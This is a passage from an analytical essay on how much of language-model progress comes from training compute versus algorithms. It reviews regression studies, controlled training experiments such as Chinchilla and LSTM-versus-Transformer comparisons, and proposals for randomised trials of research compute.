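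The researchers also divided the variation in scores among the factors with a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could enter the regression. Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation among all models and 45 per cent among those of the major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 34 per cent depending on the sample, and shared progress 3 to 10 per cent. These shares depend on how much each factor varies as well as how strongly it affects performance. Compute's share is large partly because models at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If every developer used about the same amount, compute would explain almost none of the variation, even if it strongly affected performance.

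### How much compute explains at the frontier

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent comes from applying the regression to the best models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Compute made up 77 per cent of the total estimated contributions to log-odds for Llama 2 70B and 88 per cent for GPT-4.5.

Such percentages depend on where one starts counting compute. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if the count starts at about 10^18 FLOP, but would give about 52 and 81 per cent if it started at 10^22 FLOP. The change from one model to the other is more informative because the starting point cancels out.

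| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15 per cent, 2023 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

On this measure, compute accounts for more than all of the improvement at the frontier. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the regression uses an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. That may be too high, as a commenter on a forum post about algorithmic progress puts the figure at about 2 × 10^26, about a twentieth as much. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.9 of the 2.5 points, or about three quarters.

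GPT-4.5's model effect also suggests an overestimate. The coefficients imply that it used compute about a quarter as efficiently as OpenAI's models typically did. But a model with the highest score in its period should, if anything, have an unusually good model effect.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from that website. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, and compute contributes 1.5 points. Based on the two models' scores, the total rise is 1.8 points, so compute accounts for about 80 per cent of it. The paper's table lists a rise of 2.5, which does not match the scores. If the slope is right, compute probably explains most of the improvement at the frontier.

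The last column of the table shows the opposite pattern. Google's Flan-UL2 needed 10^23.1 FLOP to pass the 15 per cent mark in January 2023, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later passed it with a fiftieth of that compute. Shared progress and Nvidia's own techniques contributed about equally to this reduction. When the researchers included small developers, the reduction was almost 8,000-fold.

### What fixed effects leave in

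Fixed effects remove a difference between developers only if it stays constant over time. If DeepSeek's methods improved faster than its rivals' between 2023 and 2025, the extra improvement remains in the model effects, where it can again be correlated with compute. The researchers did not have enough models to let each developer's effect change over time.

The method also cannot correct for a developer's choices among its own recipes. Suppose a company tests two recipes in small experiments, finds that one is twice as efficient, and trains that one with ten times as much compute as the other. Both models come from the same developer in the same period, so the fixed effects cancel out. The models differ by one order of magnitude in compute and 0.3 orders of magnitude in algorithmic quality, so the fitted slope is 30 per cent too steep. If the slope of 0.79 were inflated by that much, the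 true slope would be 0.61, and the same period effect would imply shared progress of 14x instead of 7.5x.

Distillation has the opposite effect, making the slope too shallow, because a company that distils its own very large model into a small one has its highest measured efficiency at low compute. Either bias could be large, because methods vary so much within companies. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, even after the regression removes developer and period effects.

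Unreleased models can also bias the slope in either direction. If a company releases only models that reach some minimum score, the small ones that qualify will have unusually good recipes, and the slope will be too shallow. If it withholds disappointing large models but releases small ones regardless of their scores, the slope will be too steep.

The sample also contains less independent information than its size suggests. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 entries derive from only 211 base models. The researchers assigned each fine-tuned version the same training data as its base model. As a result, many models have different scores but the same recorded compute.

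### Selecting models by their performance

Fitting the slope only to frontier models, which many analysts care about most, adds a bias even if compute and algorithmic quality are unrelated across all models. A model trained with little compute reaches the frontier only if its method is exceptionally good, while one trained with a lot of compute can get there with an ordinary method. Compute and algorithmic quality are therefore negatively correlated among frontier models.

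If log compute and performance are normally distributed, the result is

fitted slope = true slope × θ / (1 − R² × (1 − θ))

where R² is the share of the variation in performance that compute explains among all models, and θ is the variance of performance among the selected models divided by its variance among all models. If R² is 0.5, keeping the better half of the models reduces the slope to 53 per cent of its true value, and keeping the best tenth reduces it to 29 per cent.

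With a fixed cut-off, the coefficient on release date would ideally shrink in the same proportion as the coefficient on computing power, so their ratio, which is the estimate of algorithmic progress, would not change. But a frontier is a cut-off that rises over time. If the sample contains only models that set a record, each model's score is close to the record for its date. The date then predicts the score almost perfectly, the coefficient on computing power falls towards zero, and estimated progress becomes absurdly fast.

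Selective reporting may instead raise the estimated return to compute, according to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). The paper suggests that researchers may be more likely to report compute when they used a lot of it or achieved leading results, but leaves open whether any resulting bias matters.

Mertens and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem because they estimate their main slope from all 809 models. But they chose their major developers partly by score. Seven qualified because they had more than three models and at least one score above 30 per cent, and the researchers added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because their models were well known and performed well. The sample still includes these developers' weaker models, so the bias should be milder than in a sample of record-setting models.

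Even so, the results depend heavily on the sample. The slopes below are as published, and the rates of progress are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Sample | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Shared progress, first to last period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5x | 3.5x |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2x | 1.6x |
| Major developers, less compute than the median | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7x | 1.4x |
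| Major developers, more compute than the median | 61 | 0.47 | 51x | 11x |

Splitting models by compute does not select on performance, so truncation alone does not explain why the slope is so much lower among large models. The returns to compute may really diminish on this test. The slope would also be flatter if compute were overestimated for the largest models, or if developers tended to use less efficient recipes for their biggest runs. At a slope of 0.47, compute would account for about two thirds of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, even with the high estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

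### The benchmark-linking study

Ho and colleagues' December 2025 study estimates its LLaMA slope by comparing models within the same generation, which is like giving every training recipe its own constant. All four sizes in a generation share a recipe, so the slope cannot be biased by Meta giving better recipes more compute, as it could be with developer effects alone. However, the slope depends on 12 models from one company.

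The researchers used that slope to calculate each model's algorithmic quality, which is its capability minus the slope times ln compute. They then measured how fast algorithmic quality rose among models that set capability records, excluding distilled models, and obtained the 6x a year described earlier. Because the slope comes from a separate estimate, selecting record-setters cannot flatten it. Selection favours models with good methods, but it distorts the trend only if that advantage changes over time, for instance as more companies compete for the record. Among the models with the highest algorithmic quality at each date, whatever their capability, progress was about 9x a year.

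The study also tried other ways of getting the slope, and the answer changed a great deal.

| Source of the slope | Compute slope per log unit | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| All models, ignoring release date | 0.22 | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) |
| LLaMA generations | 0.168 | 6x (1x to 50x across generations) |
| All models, with a linear trend in release date | about 0.12 | 20x (7x to 40x) |

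The study does not state the slope in the last row, but it can be calculated from the yearly gain of 0.37 index units and the 20x figure. Once the regression includes the release date, the slope is lower than the LLaMA one. Much of the steepness in the first row therefore came from compute and methods both improving over time, rather than from developers with better methods using more compute. Among models released on the same date, the correlation between compute and the quality of methods may well be negative, although errors in recorded compute would also lower the slope, and the LLaMA slopes range from 0.12 to 0.20.

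As a check that needs no slope, the researchers matched models of similar capability. They divided the index into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they took the first model and every later model that used less compute than all earlier ones, then fitted a line to these models' compute over time. The estimated reductions in compute across the ten bands ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x.

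Matching avoids selection bias in the slope but has two other problems. At the LLaMA slope, a model at the top of a band needs six times as much compute as one at the bottom with the same algorithm. Searching for models that used less and less compute therefore favours the bottom of the band, which can look like progress. Short intervals also produce extreme rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Annualising that difference would give progress of 5^12, or about 244 million, times a year. Ho and colleagues consider the check unreliable and use it only to see whether their main estimate is plausible.

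### Why estimates range from 3x to 60x

The highest figure in the range Barnett cites comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher also looked for the least compute that reached each capability level, but used a different index that averages ten benchmarks. The median reduction in compute across levels was 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights was 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x. One level, whose trend line has six models over seven months, showed a reduction of 30,000x a year. Without that level, the weighted average would be about 25x.

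Scher calls this quantity catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because developers can distil the original model or copy its methods. Scher includes distilled models because existing models will normally be available to help train later ones. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the benchmark-linking study, objects that the estimates are too high even for catch-up progress, because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer. But Shah agrees that 3x is too low. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

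| Source | Yearly factor | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8x | Compute needed for a fixed error in predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | Improvements shared by all developers, without reasoning models |
| Ho and colleagues, LLaMA slope | 6x | Algorithmic quality of the most capable models, without distilled models |
| Ho and colleagues, matching | 10x | Compute needed to match an earlier model |
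| Epoch AI | 10x (2x to 50x) | A best guess that includes compute used after the main training run |
| Scher | 16x to 60x | Catch-up, including distilled and reasoning models |

Estimates that agree may also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of about 3x to 4x a year and argues that they agree by coincidence, because one concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four such estimates into a rate of about 2.5x, giving half the weight to the cost of running models. Epoch AI is more reassured by the general agreement that progress is at least severalfold a year. But several of the estimates use the same database of training compute, so they could share its errors.

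*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that, even under one definition, an earlier estimate of the pace of progress could vary about tenfold depending on whether the analyst chose an easy or a difficult performance threshold.

The benchmark-linking study best indicates how much definitions matter, because it changes some of its choices while using largely the same data. Its estimate rises from 6x for the most capable models to 9x for those with the best algorithms, and matching models of equal capability gives 10x. Changing the source of the slope moves the estimate from 2.7x to 20x. On a logarithmic scale, that covers about two thirds of the distance between 3x and 60x, while the changes of definition cover less than a fifth. The comparison is rough, since the 20x comes from all models and the 2.7x only from record-setters. Scher's two figures differ almost fourfold because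 of averaging alone, so noise accounts for much of the upper end. Uncertainty about the compute slope therefore seems to cause more of the disagreement among recent models than differences in definition do.

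## Controlled training runs of old and new algorithms

Researchers can estimate the compute slope by training models themselves instead of relying on other people's. They train models with an old method and a new one, using several amounts of compute for each, and compare the results. Because the experimenter sets the compute budget, it doesn't depend on how good the method is, which removes the selection bias in the regressions.

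Unlike two plots of land, two training runs with the same code, data and budget differ only in chance details, such as the starting values of the parameters. Repeating the runs averages these differences out, so the experimenter does not need to assign algorithms to runs at random.

Such an experiment measures the ratio of the two methods' algorithmic quality at a particular scale. Researchers call this ratio the compute-equivalent gain. In the simple model given earlier, a gain of 3x in a small run is still 3x in a large one. Controlled runs can test that assumption, and it seems to be false for the most important change of the past decade.

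### Chinchilla and its re-analysis

The best-known controlled runs compared ways of dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of runs they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and varied model size within each. They found that the best size grew roughly as the square root of compute, so parameters and data should instead grow in equal proportion.

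Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, over 7 points more than Gopher. Because compute was equal, it cannot explain the difference in scores.

Kaplan's team had also controlled compute in its experiments, but this did not guarantee that every run had suitable settings. Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Training works best if this rate falls to a low level just as the data run out, but Kaplan's team used one schedule for runs of every length. It took the loss partway through a long schedule as the result of a shorter run. This overstated the loss of shorter runs, which contributed to the advice to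 spend most extra compute on larger models.

The 2022 study also had a problem in its analysis. Its fitted formula implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens of data per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 and the study's other two methods supported that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula and got 20. They also noticed that the original confidence interval for one exponent ran only from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. This distorted the main fit and produced the narrow interval.

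### Undoing the improvements one at a time

Hoffmann's team changed one decision within a fixed method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for a decade of improvements. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the architecture that the Transformer displaced after 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer, the basis of nearly all current language models, lets each token draw directly on earlier ones.

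They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component and measure how much worse the model performs. Starting from a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced single components with older or alternative versions and tried at least three learning rates for each variant. They then compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss the worst variant could reach.

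| Newer component | Older or alternative component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09x |
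| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05x |

The researchers then reversed four of the post-2017 changes together: activation, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. They measured a combined gain of 1.33x, while multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55x. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, they measured 7.9x, while multiplying would give 21.7x. They compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine performs worse there than it did in the original car, so the test exaggerates how much engines have improved.

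The size of this interaction is uncertain. The measured gains come from curves fitted to many runs, but estimates from individual runs are 2.7x and 5.9x. By those estimates, the combined gain from the four post-2017 changes is close to the product of their separate gains, while the gain from the full step from the LSTM falls even further short of the corresponding product.

Either way, the total is below 10x at this scale, even including the change of architecture. Gundlach and colleagues add rough estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test: 2x for mixture-of-experts models, 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured gains gives about 76x. The standard regression implies a gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023, nearly 300 times as much.

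### Gains that grow with compute

The missing gains might appear only in larger runs. To find out, the researchers trained three families of models: LSTMs, modern Transformers and Transformers with the four older components. The models ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. All used the same kind of web text and the same tokeniser, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each family. They then fitted

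loss − 1.9 = A / C^α

where C is training compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss.

| Method | Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 14% |
| Transformer with older components | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 19% |

The two kinds of Transformer improve at almost the same rate as compute grows, so the newer components act roughly like a constant multiplier on compute. The LSTM improves more slowly. It needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match an older-style Transformer trained with compute C. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore roughly doubles its advantage over the LSTM.

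Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to Transformers yields a gain of 352x, rebalancing model size against data 3.7x, and everything else 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. Because gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms, and on this measure the first two changes account for 88 per cent of the extrapolated gain. The total corresponds to about 2.1x a year, compared with 2.8x in the standard regression, and the two totals differ by a factor of 6.5.

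The researchers calculated the rebalancing gain without training any models for it. They assumed that developers followed Kaplan's advice until 2022 and Hoffmann's afterwards, although they concede that nobody knows what recipe many models used. They also used the rounded 2022 coefficients, which Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit badly. With the refitted coefficients, the same calculation gives a gain of about 2.4x instead of 3.7x. But the 88 per cent figure barely changes, because the researchers divided the rebalancing gain out of the measured gap between LSTMs and Transformers, so a smaller rebalancing gain raises the gain attributed to the architecture to about 550x.

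The extrapolation is a much bigger worry. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, judging by model size and data, so the curves extend almost five orders of magnitude beyond the experiment. The 95 per cent interval for the LSTM exponent is ±0.001, but this covers scatter around the fitted line and doesn't account for the possibility that better settings would have given a different line.

The researchers therefore varied the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, giving an LSTM exponent of 0.0605 or 0.0735. When they kept the LSTM's measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. When they let the whole curve shift, it ranged from 17x to 2.16 million, although the shifted curves contradict the losses measured in the experiment. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion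 is much safer than the estimate of 3,360x.

Even if the exponents were known exactly, the total would depend on which model gets the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The published coefficients imply that an LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute to match an older-style Transformer trained with that budget. If the LSTM gets the budget instead, the Transformer can match it with about 1/230 of the compute. The first ratio is larger because the models are compared at a much lower loss, where the LSTM is further behind.

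### Why algorithms have no single share

Dividing past progress between compute and algorithms raises the same difficulty. Suppose an experimenter obtains these scores on a capability test, without any error.

| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 50 |
| New method | 44 | 70 |

Developers started with the old method and little compute, which scored 40, and now have the new method and much more compute, which scores 70. If we change the method first, it adds 4 points and the extra compute then adds 26. If we increase compute first, it adds 10 points and the new method then adds 20. The new method therefore contributes 13 per cent of the improvement when it is added first and 67 per cent when it is added second.

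Averaging the two orders gives algorithms 12 points, or 40 per cent. This is the Shapley rule that Mertens and colleagues applied to published models. It gives each input half of the 16 points that appear only when the new method is combined with large compute. The rule is fair in a sense, but no experiment could confirm it, because neither input produces any of those points alone.

The compute slope also depends on the method. In the example, more compute adds 10 points with the old method and 26 with the new one. If all the developers in a perfectly conducted lottery used the old method, the lottery would measure the smaller effect, which would be a poor guide to the effect of compute after they switched.

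Measuring the Transformer's advantage in loss can hide its dependence on scale. The fitted curves put the modern Transformer's loss about 0.6 below the LSTM's at both 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, so the architecture's contribution to loss is about the same whether it is changed before or after compute is scaled up. Measured in compute saved, the advantage grows from about 15x to about 3,000x. Compute saved is the relevant measure for effective compute and for capability indices that rise linearly with the logarithm of compute.

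When algorithmic gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models that all use the same improved Transformer. The models' algorithmic advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow when measured against a plain Transformer.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the higher figures from the first version of the paper to show how much measured progress depended on growing compute. That version projected an efficiency gain of 21,400x between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but only 155x for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of that progress would still have come from the arrival of the Transformer.

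### Other improvements at more than one scale

If scale dependence were common, other improvements should show it too. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, using language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each took to reach an unmodified model's final loss.

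| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | 0.52x | 0.96x |

They classify the first two changes as independent of compute, since they help at both sizes, and the last two as dependent on it. (FlashAttention speeds up the chips' work without reducing the number of operations.) But the combined gain from the first two changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that trend is real, these improvements also depend on scale, and they help small models more.

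Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and one of the results looks wrong. The larger model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42, well below the unmodified model's 3.54. Under the stated rule, its gain should be at least 1x, but the published figure is 0.96x.

Sanderson and colleagues calculated the study's most striking number, a gain of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, from published figures rather than from these experiments. They used the training compute reported for translation systems in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. Different teams had chosen the methods and budgets of those systems, so the comparison was not controlled.

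A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token, which gives it more parameters for the same compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2x from this design. But *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the gain grows with compute, and its fitted law predicts more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a model that activates about 3 per cent of its experts. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the 3,360x total to about 12,000x and close most of the remaining gap with the regression.

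Hoffmann and colleagues, however, cite earlier experiments in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrank as the models grew. They warn that those experiments used a fixed amount of data, which may have understated the benefit. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out when extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law rather than its exponents. Whether the advantage grows or shrinks with model size therefore seems to depend on how experimenters scale the rest of the training setup.

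### Unequal tuning

Tuning can easily create or remove a trend with scale in comparisons of optimisers. AdamW has long been the standard, and developers of alternatives have often reported that theirs are 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these comparisons used a poorly tuned AdamW, so they carefully tuned ten optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives, which treat each layer's parameters as a matrix, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest.

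That improvement appears to fade with scale, but the fading can depend on how the training settings are adjusted for larger models. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, studied how the best learning rate and weight decay (a pull on the parameters towards zero) change with a model's width and depth. With properly scaled settings, three matrix-preconditioned optimisers, including Muon, stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the settings were scaled incorrectly.

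*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that, in models with 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was about 10 per cent faster than AdamW, while a version that holds the norms of the weight matrices fixed was 20 to 30 per cent faster, and its advantage grew with longer training. Within a year, careful controlled experiments had found some advantages that shrink, some that stay constant and some that grow.

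The LSTM comparison is vulnerable in the same way. The researchers took reasonable precautions. They checked that two layers did worse than one, and they switched off dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting that raised the LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. But they chose learning rates from short trials with 5 per cent of the recommended data, and they found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs. If LSTMs had received the years of scaling research that Transformers did, their exponent might be higher, and a modest increase would cut the extrapolated total several-fold.

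*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM, and finds that xLSTM reaches a lower loss for the same training compute. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately excluded such later variants because nobody had them in 2017, which is the right choice for measuring historical progress. But the poor scaling they measured is that of a particular LSTM recipe, and may not apply to other networks that read one token at a time.

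### Data and training after pretraining

Experiments measure only the improvements that researchers choose to test. Gundlach and colleagues did not test datasets, partly because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, yet data may matter more than anything they tested. Their Transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with a study that used the same tokeniser and slightly different data, whereas Hoffmann's team found 0.154 with another tokeniser and other data. That difference is more than twice the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. The comparison within one experiment is still fair because both methods use the same data, but another dataset might have given a different gap.

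In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied the data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a representative public model recipe and dataset, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of comparing losses. At the largest budget, six years of better data were worth 12.0x and better recipes over the same period were worth 3.7x.

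The gains of 12.0x and 3.7x would multiply to 44x if they did not overlap, but improving both together gave only 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. As with the LSTM and the Transformer, effects that add in one unit need not multiply when measured in compute.

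Better data may also help less at the frontier. Patel and Han suggest that a small model can learn only some of what is in its data, while a large one can absorb mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs but eventually hurt large ones. If so, an experiment at 10^19 FLOP overstates the role of data in frontier models. It probably also understates the role of recipes, since many recipe changes are meant to prevent instability in large runs, which is rare in small ones.

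None of these experiments covers post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. That is more than the 7.9x gain they measured at small scale for all the changes they tested. Forethought expects the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models to depend strongly on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward success. Nobody has published a curve showing how the gain from this training varies with compute.

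### Algorithms found while compute was growing

If the largest algorithmic gains need large training runs, a shortage of compute might slow algorithmic progress as well. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the idea with a deliberately extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to 200 achieves nothing until compute grows too. Forethought infers that a legal cap on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than the usual estimate of 3x a year suggests.

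A shortage of compute might also make improvements harder to find. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that the most valuable algorithms can look useless or even harmful in small experiments, so developers without much compute may discard them. Josephson also reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer developers can afford runs near the frontier.

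Cunningham and colleagues accept that past improvements have favoured large scale, but suggest that this may be a result of growing budgets, an example of what economists call directed technical change. Developers who expected more compute every year had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs, and they had the chips to test them. If they had faced a long-lasting limit on compute, they might have looked for ways to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

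The Transformer fits this account fairly well. Sanderson and colleagues explain that its main advantage is processing all the tokens of a text in parallel, which is most useful to developers with a lot of hardware. Rebalancing fits less well, because it corrected a mistake that had little effect until training runs became large.

Ablations compare algorithms that researchers found while compute was growing, so they cannot show what the same researchers would have found without that growth. To learn that, an experimenter would have to vary the compute available to researchers while they search for new algorithms.

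## A proposed trial of random computing budgets for research teams

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill suggested an experiment that would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers. They also wanted scaling experiments to check whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

Whitfill and Wu announced a similar plan in August 2025. Their estimates from company data had supported opposite conclusions about how easily labour can replace research compute, so they planned randomised trials to find out. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues suggested that AI companies give teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute. They conceded that this would be expensive and offered two cheaper options: using AI agents in place of human researchers, or surveying research managers. Parker Whitfill is an author of all three proposals, and none specifies the number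 of teams, the size of the budgets or the way to score the results.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial by early December 2026. Two of the 2026 paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, named further work on their model as the next step and did not announce a trial. The closest experiment is a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants received one of two AI models at random and had eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot varied AI assistance rather than compute, but a compute trial could also report its results as the hours of work that a larger budget saves.

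Without a trial, researchers have to rely on correlations. *Chasing Compute* examines 5,889 papers on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) from major computer science conferences and relates the authors' access to chips to how their research fared. But researchers with more chips may also have more experience or better colleagues, so selection bias may affect this comparison too.

The missing number matters in a current dispute. METR estimated that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the company would also have expanded its research compute, and puts AI's share below 50 per cent. The calculation assumes that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute makes progress 1.37 times as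 fast. Tadepalli argues that the conclusion does not depend on this formula, but the exponent of 0.45 is an assumption that a trial could test, at least for the kind of teams that took part.

### Three kinds of random budget

A compute lottery can answer different questions, depending on what the compute is for and when teams learn how much they will get.

If the lottery sets the training budget for finished recipes, as in the invented example earlier, researchers can estimate the compute slope. Each recipe must include rules for choosing the model size, the amount of data and the learning rate at any budget, so that nobody has to adjust it after the draw.

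If teams learn their training budget before they start work, they can choose methods that suit it. In the invented example, doubling the compute for finished recipes added 3.5 points to a capability index. Suppose a doubling announced in advance adds 4.5 points. The extra point comes from adaptation, so dividing 4.5 by 0.693 (the natural log of 2) would overstate the compute slope. Adaptation could also narrow the gap between large and small budgets, since teams with small budgets may work harder on efficiency. The total effect, including adaptation, is more useful for predicting the results of a long-lasting legal cap on training runs, because developers would have time to adjust.

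To answer the research question, the lottery sets how much compute each team may use for experiments, and the organisers train every final recipe with the same amount of compute.

| What the lottery sets | When teams learn the result | Training compute for the final comparison | What the trial measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training budget | After they finish the recipe | Differs by lottery | Compute slope |
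| Training budget | Before they start work | Differs by lottery | Total effect of training compute, including adaptation |
| Research budget | Before they start work | Same for everyone | Effect of research compute on algorithmic progress |

A trial that varies only computing budgets measures the return to compute for teams of their existing size. It doesn't measure how well labour can replace compute, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both. Organisers could give some teams extra researchers, some extra compute, some both and some neither. If the larger teams gained proportionally more from extra compute, the two inputs would be complements, meaning each is more useful when there is plenty of the other. But estimating this difference in gains as precisely as the average effect of compute takes about four times as many teams.

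### Random grants to small firms in Sri Lanka

Development economists faced a similar problem in measuring how much small firms gain from extra capital. Capital could look more productive than it is if abler owners invest more, or less productive if only the ablest owners survive with very little of it. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008), in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, solved this by giving capital to firms at random. CEPR, a network of economists, describes the study as the first randomised trial of the effect of capital on firms.

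The researchers recruited 408 firms, such as small groceries, tailors and bicycle repairers. None had paid employees or more than 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) of capital besides land and buildings. A computer drew the winners separately within each district and each zone of tsunami damage. According to J-PAL's *Offering Cash and In-Kind Transfers to Grow and Sustain Microenterprises*, 146 firms were due to receive 10,000 rupees, 82 to receive 20,000, and 180 to receive no grant. About half the grants were cash, and the rest were equipment or stock that the owner chose. The two grant sizes equalled about 55 and 110 per cent of the median firm's capital, so there was a good chance of detecting their effects in noisy data. The researchers then surveyed the firms every quarter for two years.

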